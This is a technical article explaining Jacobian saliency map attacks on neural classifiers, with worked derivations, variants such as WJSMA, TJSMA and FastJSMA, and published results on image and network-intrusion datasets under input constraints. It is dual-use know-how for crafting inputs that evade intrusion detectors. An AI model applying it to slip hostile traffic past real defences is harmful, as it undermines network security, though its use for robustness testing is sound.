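# Jacobian saliency map attacks and the choice of perturbation size for constrained inputs

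## Classifiers, adversarial examples and inputs that cannot be changed freely

A Jacobian saliency map attack tests how easily a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, errs when someone deliberately alters an input. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and tried it on images of handwritten digits. The method suits images because a pixel can take any brightness, regardless of its neighbours, and the result is still an image. In records of network traffic, some combinations of values are impossible. Of the two protocols that carry most internet traffic, TCP opens and closes connections with markers called flags, while UDP has neither connections nor flags. A UDP record with TCP flags therefore describes traffic that could not exist, and a classifier's mistake on it is poor evidence of a weakness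 that anyone could exploit. On such data, the size of each change determines whether the altered input is possible.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a score, called a logit, for each class. The features of an image are its pixel values; those of a network traffic record might include the duration, the bytes sent and the number of failed logins. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the class with the highest probability.

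Take a toy classifier with two features, each between 0 and 1, and two classes, "benign" and "attack". Its logits are

$$z_{\text{benign}} = 2x_2 - x_1, \qquad z_{\text{attack}} = 3x_1 - x_2.$$

For the input (0.5, 0.5) the logits are 0.5 and 1.0, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62. The answer is "attack".

A derivative is the rate at which an output changes as one feature rises and the others stay put. The Jacobian is the table of all these derivatives, one for every pair of class output and input feature. Papernot and colleagues call it the forward derivative. An attack can compute it from the logits or from the probabilities:

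| Output | Per unit of x₁ | Per unit of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Benign logit | −1 | 2 |
| Attack logit | 3 | −1 |
| Benign probability | −0.94 | 0.71 |
| Attack probability | 0.94 | −0.71 |

According to the table, raising x₂ by 0.1 should add about 0.071 to the benign probability. The true gain is 0.073. The estimate is close because the step is small and the toy classifier is nearly linear. A derivative is exact only at the point where it is computed, and a deep network is far less linear, so an attack that takes several steps usually recomputes the table after each one.

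### Adversarial examples and the smallest change

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier gives a wrong output. In the toy case, raising x₂ from 0.5 to 0.7 brings the logits to 0.9 for "benign" and 0.8 for "attack", so the output changes from "attack" to "benign". The new output is wrong only if the altered record still describes an attack. *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020) therefore requires an altered network flow to keep its attack behaviour. For example, a denial-of-service attack must still flood a machine with traffic after the alteration.

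An untargeted attack tries to make the classifier output any wrong class, while a targeted attack tries to make it output a particular one. With only two classes, these goals are the same. In intrusion detection, where the classifier detects hostile traffic, the natural target is "benign". Papernot and colleagues also list a weaker goal, lowering the classifier's confidence, and they distinguish attacks that start from an existing input from attacks that may create one from scratch.

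Computing a Jacobian directly requires white-box access, meaning knowledge of the classifier's internals. The 2015 method needs the network's architecture and trained weights, but not its training data. Few outsiders have this much access, and in 2020 Sheatsley and colleagues described white-box access as a worst case, comparable to an insider threat. People testing their own classifier normally have it.

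Papernot and colleagues state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x+\delta) = y^{*}$$

Here *x* is the original input, δ the change, *F* the classifier and *y\** the output that the attacker wants. The bars denote some measure of size. An exact solution is hard to find for a deep network because its output surface is full of curves and dips, so practical attacks use shortcuts such as the saliency map. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) adds a second condition, that *x* + δ must also belong to the set of inputs that the domain permits. An attack that ignores this condition can have a high success rate even when most of its successes are impossible records. The valid success rate avoids this problem because it is the share of attacked inputs that are both misclassified and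 compliant with every constraint.

Three measures of size are common. For the change δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0):

- the ℓ0 distance is the number of features changed, whatever the size of each change: 2;
- the ℓ2 distance is the ordinary straight-line length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5;
- the ℓ∞ distance is the largest single change, 0.4.

The solution to the optimisation problem depends on how the change is measured. Under ℓ0, the smallest change that moves the toy classifier's input from (0.5, 0.5) to the class boundary alters one feature, for example by lowering x₁ by 0.125. Under ℓ2, the smallest change lowers x₁ by 0.08 and raises x₂ by 0.06, a length of 0.1. Under ℓ∞, it moves both features by about 0.071. An attacker who controls only one of the two features can use only the ℓ0 change.

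### Why count features, and why some object

Image researchers use ℓ2 and ℓ∞ as rough proxies for what a person would notice, but nobody inspects traffic records by eye in that way. Sheatsley and colleagues (2021) give two reasons for preferring ℓ0 on such data. First, features of different types have no common unit, so a length that adds seconds, bytes and logins together has no clear meaning. Second, which features an attacker can alter matters more than how finely the attacker can adjust all of them.

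Changing only a few features can still change the correct decision. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular data. They give the example of a loan application in which "employment status" changes from employed to unemployed. Only one feature changes, so the ℓ0 distance is 1, the smallest possible for any change, but the applicant's risk is now different and a refusal would be right.

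Researchers have not settled this question. Of the 53 studies, 34 used some ℓ-type distance as an attack objective, which Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute partly to habits inherited from image attacks and partly to the lack of a standard alternative. Kireev and colleagues, whose study is in that review, reject the requirement that an altered record keep its original meaning. They consider the threat real whenever a feasible record gets the attacker what they want, even if its true class has changed. ℓ0 is a reasonable measure of how many fields an attacker must control, but it does not measure whether the record still means the same thing, so a tester needs a separate check for that.

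### Turning records into numbers

A raw traffic record mixes numbers of very different sizes with words such as "tcp" and "http". Testers usually bring the numbers onto a common scale from 0 to 1:

$$x' = \frac{x - \min}{\max - \min}$$

If a count of connections that runs from 0 to 500 is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 equals 50 connections. For a feature that runs from 0 to 50,000 bytes, the same change equals 5,000 bytes. Converting a step size to the original units therefore requires each feature's minimum and maximum.

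One-hot encoding replaces a categorical feature, whose values are words, with one column per category. In each record, exactly one of these columns is 1 and the rest are 0. With columns for TCP, UDP and ICMP (a protocol for error and status messages), a UDP record is encoded as (0, 1, 0), and switching it to TCP gives (1, 0, 0). Neither (0.3, 0.7, 0) nor (1, 1, 0) represents a protocol.

This encoding also distorts distances. Switching category changes two columns by 1 each, so the ℓ2 distance is always √2, about 1.41, regardless of how different the two categories are. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) objects to ℓ2 on the grounds that changing a numerical feature can often fool the same classifier at a far smaller distance. ℓ0 has a milder version of the problem. The switch counts as 2 changes if one counts columns and 1 if one counts original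 features, so an ℓ0 figure is ambiguous unless the tester states which they counted.

### Kinds of restriction

Restrictions on a feature take four main forms.

| Restriction | Example |
|---|---|
| Allowed values | An age is a whole number from 0 to 120; a yes/no column holds 0 or 1 |
| One-way change | An attacker adds bytes to the end of a malicious program but removes none |
| Fixed feature | A date of birth or a blood group stays as it is |
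| Relation between features | Total debt equals mortgage debt plus credit-card debt |

The malware example comes from Sheatsley and colleagues in 2020, and the others from Dyrmishi and colleagues, whose scheme does not list one-way changes separately. They have their own entry here because they allow steps of only one sign. Published attacks vary in which of these restrictions they enforce. Of the 53 studies in the 2025 review, 38 enforced allowed values, 33 kept some features fixed and 28 handled relations between features, but only 13 did all three.

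Even a mild restriction on the inputs can change the size of the perturbation an attack needs. In the toy classifier, if x₁ is fixed, x₂ must rise by 0.167 to reach the boundary. If x₂ can take only the values 0, 0.5 and 1, the smallest change that alters the answer is 0.5, three times as large. A test that raises x₂ in steps of 0.05 would count the attack as successful at 0.7, a value that x₂ never takes.

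Restrictions also differ in where they come from. A domain constraint is a rule that every possible input obeys, such as TCP flags appearing only in TCP traffic. An attacker constraint limits what a particular attacker can change. Sheatsley and colleagues give the example of round-trip time, the delay before a reply arrives, which depends on the network between the two machines, and the attacker may not control that network. A record that breaks a domain constraint is impossible, and a simple filter can discard it before it reaches the classifier. A record that breaks only an attacker constraint looks normal and would pass the filter, but this attacker could not have produced it, so counting it overstates the threat.

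The terms vary between papers. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues used "adversarial constraints" for the requirement that the attack still serve its purpose. In their example, a flooding attack's scaled packet rate must stay between roughly 0.75 and 1.0, the range observed for that class.

### Two datasets and their faults

Much of the evidence on constrained inputs comes from two public collections of network records. One of them, NSL-KDD, has 41 features, which become 123 columns after encoding in the 2020 experiments of Sheatsley and colleagues. It holds 125,973 training records and about 22,500 test records. Its five classes are normal traffic, probing, denial of service, intrusion from a remote machine, and the escalation of an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's. A single column, "flag", summarizes the course of each connection. The constraints that Sheatsley and colleagues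 extracted from the data allow UDP records only one value in this column, SF, the code for a normal exchange. Sample rows published by Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, fit this rule. A UDP name lookup has SF, while several TCP rows have S0, the code for a connection attempt that got no reply.

The underlying traffic dates from 1998, when a United States military research programme generated nine weeks of largely scripted network activity. The 2009 revision, NSL-KDD, removed duplicate records, which had biased classifiers towards the most frequent kinds of traffic. It also favoured records that are hard to classify, which helps explain why the networks of Sheatsley and colleagues reach only about 77% accuracy on it before any attack. The University of New Brunswick, which published the revision, acknowledges that it "may not be a perfect representative of existing real networks",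 and its page now lists the dataset as unavailable. According to *Data-Driven Network Intrusion Detection* (2020), removing the duplicates also had a drawback, since frequent records can carry information. *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) adds that collections of this age contain outdated protocols and leave out encrypted traffic. Fraunhofer FKIE advises using NSL-KDD "with reservations, if at all".

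UNSW-NB15 dates from 2015. The Australian university UNSW, which publishes it, lists nine types of attack, 49 features including the class label, 175,341 training records and 82,332 test records. Sheatsley and colleagues give 83,332 test records, probably by mistake. Their classifier takes 196 inputs after encoding. UNSW describes the normal traffic as real and modern, but Fraunhofer FKIE's *UNSW-NB15* lists it as synthetic, produced by the same traffic generator as the attacks over a total of 31 hours. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports limited documentation, wrong labels, traces of the simulation and a lack of variety, and warns that these problems may make conclusions drawn from the dataset less sound.

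Such faults are common in the field. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) summarises an analysis by Flood and colleagues, which found six recurring design flaws in seven popular benchmarks, including inaccurate labels and features that depend heavily on one another. These dependencies affect constraints directly, because some rules that a tester extracts from such a dataset may come from how its makers generated the traffic and not apply to any real network. Both datasets remain useful for comparing attacks under known rules, but they are weak evidence of how a classifier would perform on a network running today.

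### Three settings

A tester using the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA) has to choose which feature to change, how far to move it in one iteration (the step size, θ), and how many features the attack may change before it stops (the budget, Υ). The attack ranks the candidates with a saliency map, which scores each feature or pair of features by how well changing it serves the attacker's goal. The step size is measured on the scale of the classifier's input. Its sign gives the direction, and the move cannot exceed the distance to the feature's limit in that direction. With θ = 0.1, a single step on the protocol columns of a UDP record can produce (0.1, 1, 0), which matches no traffic.

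## Using the Jacobian to choose which features to change

JSMA makes its changes in a loop. It starts from an existing input, a target class, a step size and a budget. In the general version that Papernot and colleagues describe, each iteration runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input, including the changes from earlier iterations.
2. Combine the derivatives into a saliency map, with one score per feature.
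3. Change the feature with the highest score by θ.
4. Stop if the classifier now outputs the target class or if the budget has run out. Otherwise, go back to step 1.

The version for images also drops a pixel from the search once its brightness reaches 0 or 1, and stops if no pixels remain. The search is greedy, meaning each iteration makes the change that looks best at that moment, and no later iteration undoes it. A failed run therefore does not prove that the classifier withstands every change within the budget, because a different set of features might have worked.

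### Computing the derivatives

A deep network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant to each sum and applies a curved function, called the activation function, to the result. To find the effect of one feature on the outputs, the attack follows a small change in that feature through the layers. If $H_k$ is the output of layer *k*, $W_k$ its weights, $b_k$ its constants and $a_k$ its activation function, the chain rule gives

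$$\frac{\partial H_k}{\partial x_i} = a_k'\left(W_k H_{k-1} + b_k\right) \times \left(W_k \frac{\partial H_{k-1}}{\partial x_i}\right),$$

where the multiplication sign pairs each unit's slope with its own sum. Repeating this up to the last layer yields one column of the Jacobian. Training a network uses similar derivatives, but those describe how the network's error responds to its weights, whereas JSMA needs to know how the outputs respond to the inputs. The calculation works for any network that has no internal loops and whose activation functions have derivatives.

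Papernot and colleagues illustrate it with a very small network that has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. They trained it to compute the logical AND, so that the output should be 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. Inputs may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and rounding decides whether they count as 0 or 1. With the first input at 1, moving the second from 0.37 to 0.43 lifts the output from 0.11 to 0.95. Both 0.37 and 0.43 round to 0, so the right answer is still 0, but the output now rounds to 1. (The paper gives the size of this change as 0.05, although its own figures make it 0.06.)

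The output rises by 0.84 over a distance of 0.06, an average slope of 14. The surface is almost flat elsewhere, including where either input is near 0, so Papernot and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are harder to find near (1, 0) than near (1, 0.4). This is true for small steps, but a single step of 0.5 from (1, 0) would cross the steep part, even though the derivative at (1, 0) is small. The Jacobian is therefore a better guide for a pixel that can increase gradually than for a binary feature that must change from 0 to 1 in one step.

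### The two saliency maps

With more than one class, the attack has to boil several derivatives per feature down to a single score. Let $f_j$ be the classifier's output for class *j* and *t* the target class. Two quantities matter for feature *i*:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i}.$$

The first is the rate at which the target's output grows as the feature rises, and the second is the combined rate for all the other classes. If the attack increases features, it uses the map

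$$S^{+}_i = \alpha_i\,|\beta_i| \quad \text{when } \alpha_i > 0 \text{ and } \beta_i < 0,$$

and gives every other feature a score of 0. The condition on α rejects features whose increase would lower the target's output. The condition on β rejects features whose increase would raise the other classes' outputs in total, even if the target's output rose too. If the attack decreases features, every sign flips:

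$$S^{-}_i = |\alpha_i|\,\beta_i \quad \text{when } \alpha_i < 0 \text{ and } \beta_i > 0,$$

with a score of 0 for all other features. Here a positive α disqualifies a feature because lowering it would lower the target's output, and a negative β disqualifies it because lowering it would help the other classes.

For the toy classifier of the previous section, with "benign" as the target and derivatives of the logits, the scores are:

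| Feature | α (benign) | β (attack) | Score for raising | Score for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| x₂ | 2 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

An attack that raises features can use only x₂. Starting from (0.5, 0.5) with θ = 0.1, it reaches "benign" after two iterations, when x₂ = 0.7. An attack that lowers features can use only x₁ and also needs two iterations. No feature can have a positive score in both maps, because one requires a positive α and the other a negative one. The 2015 attack uses a single map throughout a run, so the tester must choose one direction for all features in advance. AJSMA, the later variant for constrained data, chooses a direction for each feature separately.

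Multiplying α by |β| favours features that raise the target output and lower the others by moderate amounts over features that do one of these strongly. Suppose there are two classes, and one feature has α = 3 and β = −3 while another has α = 6 and β = −1. The first feature scores 9 and the second scores 6. However, the classifier's answer depends on the gap between the two outputs, which closes by 6 per unit of change in the first feature and by 7 per unit in the second. The map is a rule of thumb, and Papernot and colleagues say that other maps are possible and that the choice affects how many features the attack has to change.

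"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" checks that the scores pick out meaningful features by running the attack on a completely black image, once for each digit. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, the pixels that the attack switched on form a recognisable version of the target digit. The paper also uses the map to estimate how difficult an attack will be before running it. It defines the "adversarial distance" between an input and a target class as the share of features whose score is zero in the first iteration. A value close to 1 means that hardly any feature helps, so the attack is likely to be difficult. In the paper's experiments, averages of this measure for each pair of original and target digit resembled the difficulty measured by running the attack.

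### Searching in pairs

On images, very few pixels meet both conditions on their own. Papernot and colleagues therefore score pairs of pixels and change both by θ. For features *p* and *q*, the score is

$$S^{+}_{pq} = (\alpha_p + \alpha_q)\,|\beta_p + \beta_q|,$$

provided that the first sum is positive and the second negative. In their example, one pixel has α = 5 and β = 0.1. It would help the target a great deal, but it fails because β is slightly above zero. Another has α = −0.5 and β = −6. It would push the other classes down strongly, but it fails because it also lowers the target a little. Together they have sums of 4.5 and −5.9, which meet both conditions, and the score is 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55.

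*Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) documents a widely used implementation of the Jacobian saliency map attack. It gives the formula for single features and mentions only in a footnote that both the library and the original paper select features in pairs. Implementing the formula as printed produces a different, and probably weaker, attack.

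Changing features in pairs has two side effects that matter little for images but more for records. First, each iteration usually adds two changed features, which is coarse when a record has 41 features and an attacker controls perhaps five. Second, both features move in the same direction, but switching a one-hot column group from UDP to TCP requires one column to fall and another to rise, and neither map has a score for such a pair.

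### Logits or probabilities

The formulas above leave open whether $f_j$ is a logit or a probability. The difference is large. Write $p_j$ for the probabilities that softmax produces. They always add up to 1, so their derivatives with respect to any feature add up to 0:

$$\sum_j p_j = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_j \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial x_i} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \beta_i = -\alpha_i.$$

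If the target's probability rises, the others must fall by the same total amount. The two sign conditions become one condition, and the score becomes

$$S^{+}_i = \alpha_i^2 \quad \text{for } \alpha_i > 0.$$

In the toy classifier's table of derivatives, the two probability entries for each feature therefore differ only in sign. Ranking features by the squared derivative gives the same order as ranking them by the derivative, so the β term does not change the ranking.

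The pair search becomes redundant too. The score of a pair is now $(\alpha_p + \alpha_q)^2$, so the best pair is the two features with the largest derivatives, and sorting the features by derivative finds them.

Logits have no fixed sum, so changing a feature can raise all of them, lower all of them, or raise some and lower others. This means α and β carry separate information, and the two conditions can reject different features. Papernot and colleagues compute the Jacobian from the layer before softmax partly for this reason. They also write that softmax introduces extreme variations in the derivatives, which makes the saliency map less accurate. They report better results with the earlier layer but give no figures for the comparison.

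The variation appears even with two classes, where the derivative of the target's probability *p* equals $p(1-p)$ times the derivative of the gap between the two logits. At the class boundary, *p* is 0.5 and the factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25. If the target's logit trails by 10, the factor is about 0.00005, so a feature with the same effect on the logits has a derivative about 5,500 times smaller. With two classes, the factor is the same for every feature, so it doesn't change their order unless the derivatives are so small that the computer rounds them to zero. With more classes, the order can also change.

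Using logits also has a drawback, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. If a class has a logit of −100, raising it to −90 leaves the class's probability practically zero. Lowering the largest logit from 10 to 0, however, changes the output greatly. JSMA on logits gives both changes equal weight, so it may reject a useful pixel because the pixel also raises the logit of a class whose probability would stay practically zero.

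Carlini and Wagner found this problem while examining defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks against adversarial examples. It trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one, which also makes the logits much larger. In their digit classifier, the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. Earlier tests had found that distillation cut JSMA's success rate to 0.45%. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by 100, took derivatives of the resulting probabilities and replaced the product α|β| with the difference α − β. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, because distillation had disturbed the ranking of the pixels but left the network as easy to fool as before.

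They also found that, with these changes, searching one pixel at a time did no worse than searching in pairs. This follows from the derivation above, because α − β equals 2α for probabilities, so a pair search adds nothing to a ranking of single pixels.

Published JSMA results can use either logits or probabilities. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) call these versions JSMA-Z and JSMA-F, respectively. The attack's inventors told them that they had switched to probabilities when testing distilled networks. Two success rates are hard to compare unless we know whether each attack used logits or probabilities.

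### What the search costs

Among *M* features there are *M*(*M* − 1)/2 pairs, and JSMA scores all of them in every iteration.

| Input | Features | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD record after encoding | 123 | 7,503 |
| UNSW-NB15 record after encoding | 196 | 19,110 |
| Digit image, 28 × 28 | 784 | 306,936 |
| Colour image, 299 × 299 × 3 | 268,203 | about 36 billion |

Papernot and colleagues needed less than a second per digit image. The last row is the input size of Inception v3, the network for large photographs that Carlini and Wagner used in their second paper. Storing the scores for all of its pairs at once would take about 144 gigabytes, at 4 bytes per score. Larger groups are even more numerous, with about 80 million groups of three in the digit images alone.

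Computing the Jacobian is the part that takes less computation, and the attack does not need all of it. Neural network software can compute the derivatives of any single number with respect to all inputs in one backward pass. One pass for the target's logit gives every α, and one pass for the sum of the other logits gives every β, so each iteration needs only two passes, regardless of the number of classes. An implementation that computes the full Jacobian runs one pass per class and then adds together the results for the non-target classes.

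For the network records, the whole pair search is trivial. Whatever limits JSMA on such data, it is not the number of pairs.

### Weighting by probability

Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, correct JSMA's failure to distinguish between likely and unlikely non-target classes. Their example is an input for which three classes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01, all others have 0, and the second class is the target. To make the target the most probable class, an attack has to take probability away from the first class. The third has very little probability and the rest have none, but JSMA gives their logits the same weight as the first class's.

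Weighted JSMA, or WJSMA, multiplies each rival's derivative by that rival's current probability:

$$\beta^{W}_i = \sum_{k \neq t} p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}, \qquad S^{W}_i = \alpha_i\,|\beta^{W}_i| \quad \text{when } \alpha_i > 0 \text{ and } \beta^{W}_i < 0.$$

All other features again score 0. Here $z_k$ is the logit of class *k* and α is the derivative of the target's logit. The pair version first adds up the derivatives of the two features, as in JSMA. The justification comes from the derivative of the logarithm of the target's probability:

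$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - p_t)\,\alpha_i - \beta^{W}_i.$$

If α is positive and the weighted sum is negative, both terms increase the derivative. Increasing any feature with a positive WJSMA score therefore raises the target's probability, at least when the step is small enough.

JSMA does not guarantee this. If raising a feature in the example changed the three logits at rates of 3, 1 and −5, JSMA would compute α = 1 and β = 3 − 5 = −2 and accept the feature with a score of 2. But β is negative only because the third logit falls, which hardly matters because that class has a probability of just 0.01. WJSMA would reject the feature because the weighted sum, 0.5 × 3 − 0.01 × 5 = 1.45, is positive. The logarithm of the target's probability would change at a rate of 0.51 − 1.45 = −0.94, so raising the feature would make the target less likely.

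With only two classes, the weighting doesn't change the order of the features, because there is only one other class and its probability multiplies every feature's score by the same number. WJSMA and JSMA on logits therefore choose the same features for an intrusion detector that separates "benign" from "attack".

### Weighting by remaining range

A steep derivative is of little use if the feature has almost no room left to move. Taylor JSMA, or TJSMA, the second attack of Combey and colleagues, takes this into account by means of the remaining range, the distance that a feature can still cover before it reaches its limit. For increases, it is $r_i = x_{\max} - x_i$. TJSMA multiplies both quantities by it:

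$$S^{T}_i = (r_i\,\alpha_i)\,|r_i\,\beta^{W}_i| = r_i^2\, S^{W}_i.$$

In the pair version, each feature's derivatives are multiplied by its own remaining range before the two are added:

$$S^{T}_{pq} = (r_p\alpha_p + r_q\alpha_q)\,|r_p\beta^{W}_p + r_q\beta^{W}_q|,$$

again with a score of zero if the first bracket is negative or the expression between the bars is positive. For decreases, the remaining range is $x_i - x_{\min}$.

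TJSMA squares the remaining range, so it scores features with more room to change much higher. If two features have the same WJSMA score but values of 0.4 and 0.9, the first has six times the remaining range and therefore 36 times the TJSMA score.

The formula suits the step size that Combey and colleagues used. With θ = 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, every selected feature moves to its maximum, so $r_i$ is the distance it moves, and $r_i\alpha_i$ estimates the resulting change in the target's logit. With θ = 0.1, the features at 0.4 and 0.9 would both move by 0.1. The next step would have the same estimated effect for either, but TJSMA would still score the first 36 times as high. A tester with a smaller step size could replace $r_i$ with the smaller of θ and the remaining range, so that the score reflects how far the feature would move.

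The two papers' pseudocode also differs in when it removes a feature from the search, which makes a difference only with small steps. Papernot and colleagues remove a pixel when it reaches 0 or 1, so the attack can select it repeatedly until then. Combey and colleagues remove a feature as soon as the attack has changed it once. With θ = 0.1, a feature can change across its full range over several steps under the first rule, but by no more than 0.1 under the second.

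### How much the weighting helps

Combey and colleagues compared the three attacks on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They attacked only images that the network had classified correctly and tried every wrong class as a target. All attacks used pairs, θ = 1 and at most 56 iterations. The results for the test images were:

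| Attack | Success, MNIST | Features changed, MNIST | Success, CIFAR-10 | Features changed, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 87.3% | 44.6 | 84.9% | 46.1 |
| WJSMA | 97.0% | 38.1 | 95.0% | 38.8 |
| TJSMA | 98.7% | 35.5 | 97.0% | 37.5 |

The average number of changed features, the ℓ0 distance, covers only successful attacks, which probably understates the improvement from WJSMA and TJSMA. They succeed on many images where JSMA fails, and those images are likely to need more changes than the rest, yet their averages are still lower than JSMA's.

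The size of the gain may depend on the classifier. JSMA reached 87% on MNIST, well below the 97% in the original paper, and Combey and colleagues attribute the difference to their more accurate network. On a second, slightly less accurate network, JSMA reached 96.7% and both new attacks exceeded 99.5%, so their advantage shrank from about ten percentage points to about three.

The weighted attacks also finish sooner when images are processed one at a time. The first 1,000 test digits took 3,964 seconds with JSMA, 3,092 with WJSMA and 2,797 with TJSMA. The weighted attacks need fewer iterations, and their extra multiplications take almost no time. But when Combey and colleagues processed 1,000 images together, all three attacks took about 250 seconds. A batch finishes only when its slowest image does, and in a batch that large some images will nearly always use up the whole budget. A tester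 who works in large batches would therefore choose between these attacks by success rate and ℓ0 distance.

### Attacks without a target class

An untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong class, can compute the saliency map for the class that the classifier currently outputs. Swapping the sign conditions then selects features that lower the output for this class and raise the outputs for the others. Combey and colleagues tested untargeted versions of three attacks on 1,000 images of German traffic signs from 43 classes. JSMA succeeded on 91.4% of images and changed 20.7 features on average, compared with 95.3% and 17.6 for WJSMA, and 96.9% and 15.9 for TJSMA.

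The running times in this experiment seem to overstate TJSMA's speed advantage. Untargeted JSMA took 3,604 seconds, more than five times as long as TJSMA's 660. Judging by the success rates and the numbers of changed features, JSMA would have needed only about 1.5 times as many iterations even if every failed attack used its full budget. Combey and colleagues wrote their own version of untargeted JSMA because no public code existed, so part of the difference may come from their implementation.

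A more thorough variant, Maximal JSMA, scores every pair of features for every class, considering both increases and decreases, then makes the change with the best score. On the traffic signs, it succeeded 98.4% of the time and took 7,470 seconds. With probability weights, it succeeded 99.4% of the time and took 6,302 seconds. It is slower because it computes many more scores per iteration. Of the attacks in this comparison, only the two Maximal versions can raise some features and lower others in the same run.

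### FastJSMA

The search over pairs of pixels remains the obstacle for large images. *FastJSMA*, by Gao, Xu and colleagues (presented at the computer-vision conference ICCV 2025), removes this search. Its attack is untargeted and uses two gradients to score single pixels, where a gradient is the list of derivatives of one number with respect to every input.

Both gradients come from artificial labels, which the attack uses as the target outputs for the classifier. For the "class excitation" gradient, g⁺, the label equals the real output minus 1 for the current class and plus 1 for every other class. For the "class suppression" gradient, g⁻, it equals the real output minus 1 for the current class and plus √*N* for one selected rival, where *N* is the number of classes. For each label, the attack measures the error between the label and the real outputs, then computes the derivatives of that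 error with one backward pass. This gives a weighted sum of the Jacobian's entries without computing the full Jacobian. If the error is half the sum of squared differences, for example, g⁺ is the current class's derivative minus the sum of all the others.

The attack then divides each gradient by its average size, multiplies g⁻ by *N* and adds the two. It discards pixels whose influence falls below a threshold and changes the highest-ranked of the rest. It finds a good rival class for g⁻ by trying the most probable wrong classes one after another, normally √*N* of them, and stopping at the first success. Gao and colleagues call this class probing.

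FastJSMA's scores approximate JSMA's but are not mathematically equivalent to them, though the FastJSMA paper uses both descriptions. JSMA multiplies two quantities and rejects features with the wrong signs, whereas FastJSMA adds two gradients and has no sign conditions, so the two can rank the same pixels differently.

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet18, a common image classifier. It could change 8 pixels in the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Their figures for success and time per image are:

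| Attack | Success, CIFAR-10 | Time, CIFAR-10 | Success, CIFAR-100 | Time, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 7.6% | 3 µs | 15.3% | 3 µs |
| JSMA, untargeted | 43.8% | 11,769 µs | 43.9% | 61,166 µs |
| WJSMA | 51.6% | 8,641 µs | 49.8% | 51,065 µs |
| FastJSMA | 44.0% | 339 µs | 45.3% | 751 µs |

FastJSMA matches JSMA's success and is about 35 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 81 times faster on CIFAR-100. WJSMA is slower but succeeds more often, by 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, JSMA and WJSMA ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte graphics card. FastJSMA took 7,908 microseconds per image and succeeded on 54.9% of images with a limit of 196 changed pixels. The paper describes both pixel limits as about 0.78% of the image, but 196 pixels out of 224 × 224 is 0.39%.

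The paper attributes the speed-up to how computation grows with *M* pixels and *N* classes, which it gives as *M*² × *N* for JSMA and *M* × √*N* for FastJSMA. The JSMA figure applies to a program that sums over the classes again for every pair of features. Computing α and β once per feature, with two backward passes, would remove the factor *N* from the pair search. Some of FastJSMA's measured advantage on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from how the comparison attacks were implemented, although dropping the pairs does save computation.

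FastJSMA's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 30.7% with g⁺ alone and 35.8% with g⁻ alone, so both gradients contribute. The rate rose from 35.2% with one candidate class to 44.7% with ten, so FastJSMA matches JSMA only by making several attempts per image. Raising the pixel limit from 2 to 50 increased the time only from 318 to 411 microseconds, which suggests that FastJSMA does not recompute its gradients after every change. JSMA does recompute them, so it can correct its ranking as the input changes.

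FastJSMA seems a poor trade-off for network records. It avoids a search over feature pairs but succeeds somewhat less often than WJSMA, and on NSL-KDD the search involves only 7,503 pairs. Combey et al. and Gao et al. tested their rankings only on images, where any pixel that ranks first can be changed. In a network record, the top-ranked feature may be fixed, or its only possible change may be far larger than the range over which the derivative is reliable.

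## Setting the step size, direction and budget when every feature can move

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but JSMA's usual step size, θ = +1 on a scale from 0 to 1, moves a feature all the way to its maximum. Let *g* be the target's margin, meaning the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so that the attack succeeds once *g* rises above 0. By Taylor's theorem, raising one feature *x* by θ changes the margin by

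$$g(x+\theta) - g(x) = \theta\, g'(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2 g''(\xi),$$

where ξ is some point between *x* and *x* + θ. The saliency map uses slopes such as *g*′(*x*) and ignores the last term, which reflects how much the slope changes along the way. If an attack covers the same distance in ten steps and recomputes the slope each time, the error of each step is about a hundredth as large, and the ten errors together come to about a tenth. But the attack then needs ten iterations instead of one.

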